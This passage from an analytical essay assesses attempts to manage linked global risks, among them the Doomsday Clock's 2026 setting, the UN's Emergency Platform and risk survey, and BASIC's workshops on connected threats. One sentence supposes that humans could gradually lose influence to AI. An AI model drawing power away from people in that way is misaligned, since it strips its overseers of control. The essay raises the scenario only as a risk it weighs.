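The Doomsday Clock is the best-known attempt to combine the risks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created it in 1947 to show how close humanity is to destroying itself, with midnight standing for catastrophe. Its Science and Security Board sets the clock each year after consulting sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 the board moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been (UChicago News, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026).

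The board gave reasons from each field. Three conflicts in 2025 had involved nuclear powers: Russia's war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran. New START was about to expire. Carbon dioxide had reached 150% of its preindustrial level, while the American government was dismantling its climate policies. Armed forces were adopting AI, and President Trump had revoked an earlier order on AI safety.

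The board also named a common factor, the rise of nationalistic autocracy. It described this as a "threat accelerant" that hinders cooperation and makes leaders less accountable, but not as an existential threat in itself. This is a weaker claim than Kemp's, and the board's proposed actions reflect that by addressing nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and AI one at a time.

No formula converts these judgements into seconds, so nobody can check whether four was the right number. Ord concluded that the risk from climate change has fallen while the risk from nuclear war has risen, and a single clock can't show both changes. There is also little sign that the clock changes what governments do. By the board's own account, the major powers ignored its 2025 warning and became more aggressive. They might have behaved even worse without the warning, but that would be very hard to establish.

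The United Nations has tried to prepare for what it calls complex global shocks. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* describes these as sudden catastrophes with effects too widespread for states to handle alone. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform to coordinate the response. The United Nations explained in a policy brief that this would be a set of protocols for use in an emergency, with no permanent staff or building.

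The version that governments accepted in September 2024 was more cautious. The United Nations' *Action 54(a)* commits the organisation only to "consider approaches" to a stronger response, within its existing powers and in consultation with member states. By mid-2025 officials had set up a task team and written a short paper on existing arrangements and definitions, and they planned to consult governments at the end of the year. These steps help prepare a policy, but they don't yet show that the organisation would respond faster to a real shock.

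Even a good emergency procedure would address only part of the problem. It would help after a regional nuclear war or a sudden failure of power grids, but it would not reduce emissions. It might also never be activated if humans lost influence to AI gradually, without a sudden shock.

The *UN Global risk report 2024* (2025) surveyed more than 1,100 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society in 136 countries about 28 risks. Respondents widely agreed that the risks were connected, but the institutions meant to deal with them are not organised around those connections. Respondents rated 11 of the risks as both very important and among those for which international institutions were least prepared. Most thought joint action by governments would work best, and they blamed its absence on mistrust, poor accountability and a failure to set priorities. The survey is evidence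 of what well-informed people believe, but they could all be wrong about what works.

Smaller organisations have tried to connect the specialists. The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank that works on nuclear risks, began a project on linked threats in November 2023 with money from the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation focused on nuclear weapons. Penrose (2024), in *De-siloing Existential Threats II*, describes how young experts from around the world met in four workshops, imagined the year 2045, mapped the connections between threats and wrote recommendations. Separate groups looked at AI and nuclear weapons, climate change and nuclear weapons, nuclear energy, and people affected by several threats at once.

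One group cited Sellafield, Britain's most hazardous nuclear site. In 2023 the Guardian reported that hackers linked to Russia and China had broken into its computers, possibly as early as 2015. Sellafield said it had no evidence of a successful attack, but a court fined it in 2024 for poor cybersecurity. The case is a good reason for computer specialists and nuclear engineers to talk to each other, but it concerns stored radioactive waste, and a leak would be a very different disaster from a nuclear war.

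The same group asked governments to fund disarmament education and research on the links between threats, use scenarios in their planning, and open nuclear archives. It also wanted a larger role for communities harmed by uranium mining and weapons tests. Penrose explains that these communities have often had no say in nuclear policy, which is a good reason to include them whether or not doing so lowers the risk of catastrophe. Most of the other proposals would produce more knowledge and better contacts between specialists. To learn whether they also make anyone safer, BASIC would have to follow a few of them for several years and see whether any government changed how it manages its weapons, power stations or AI systems.
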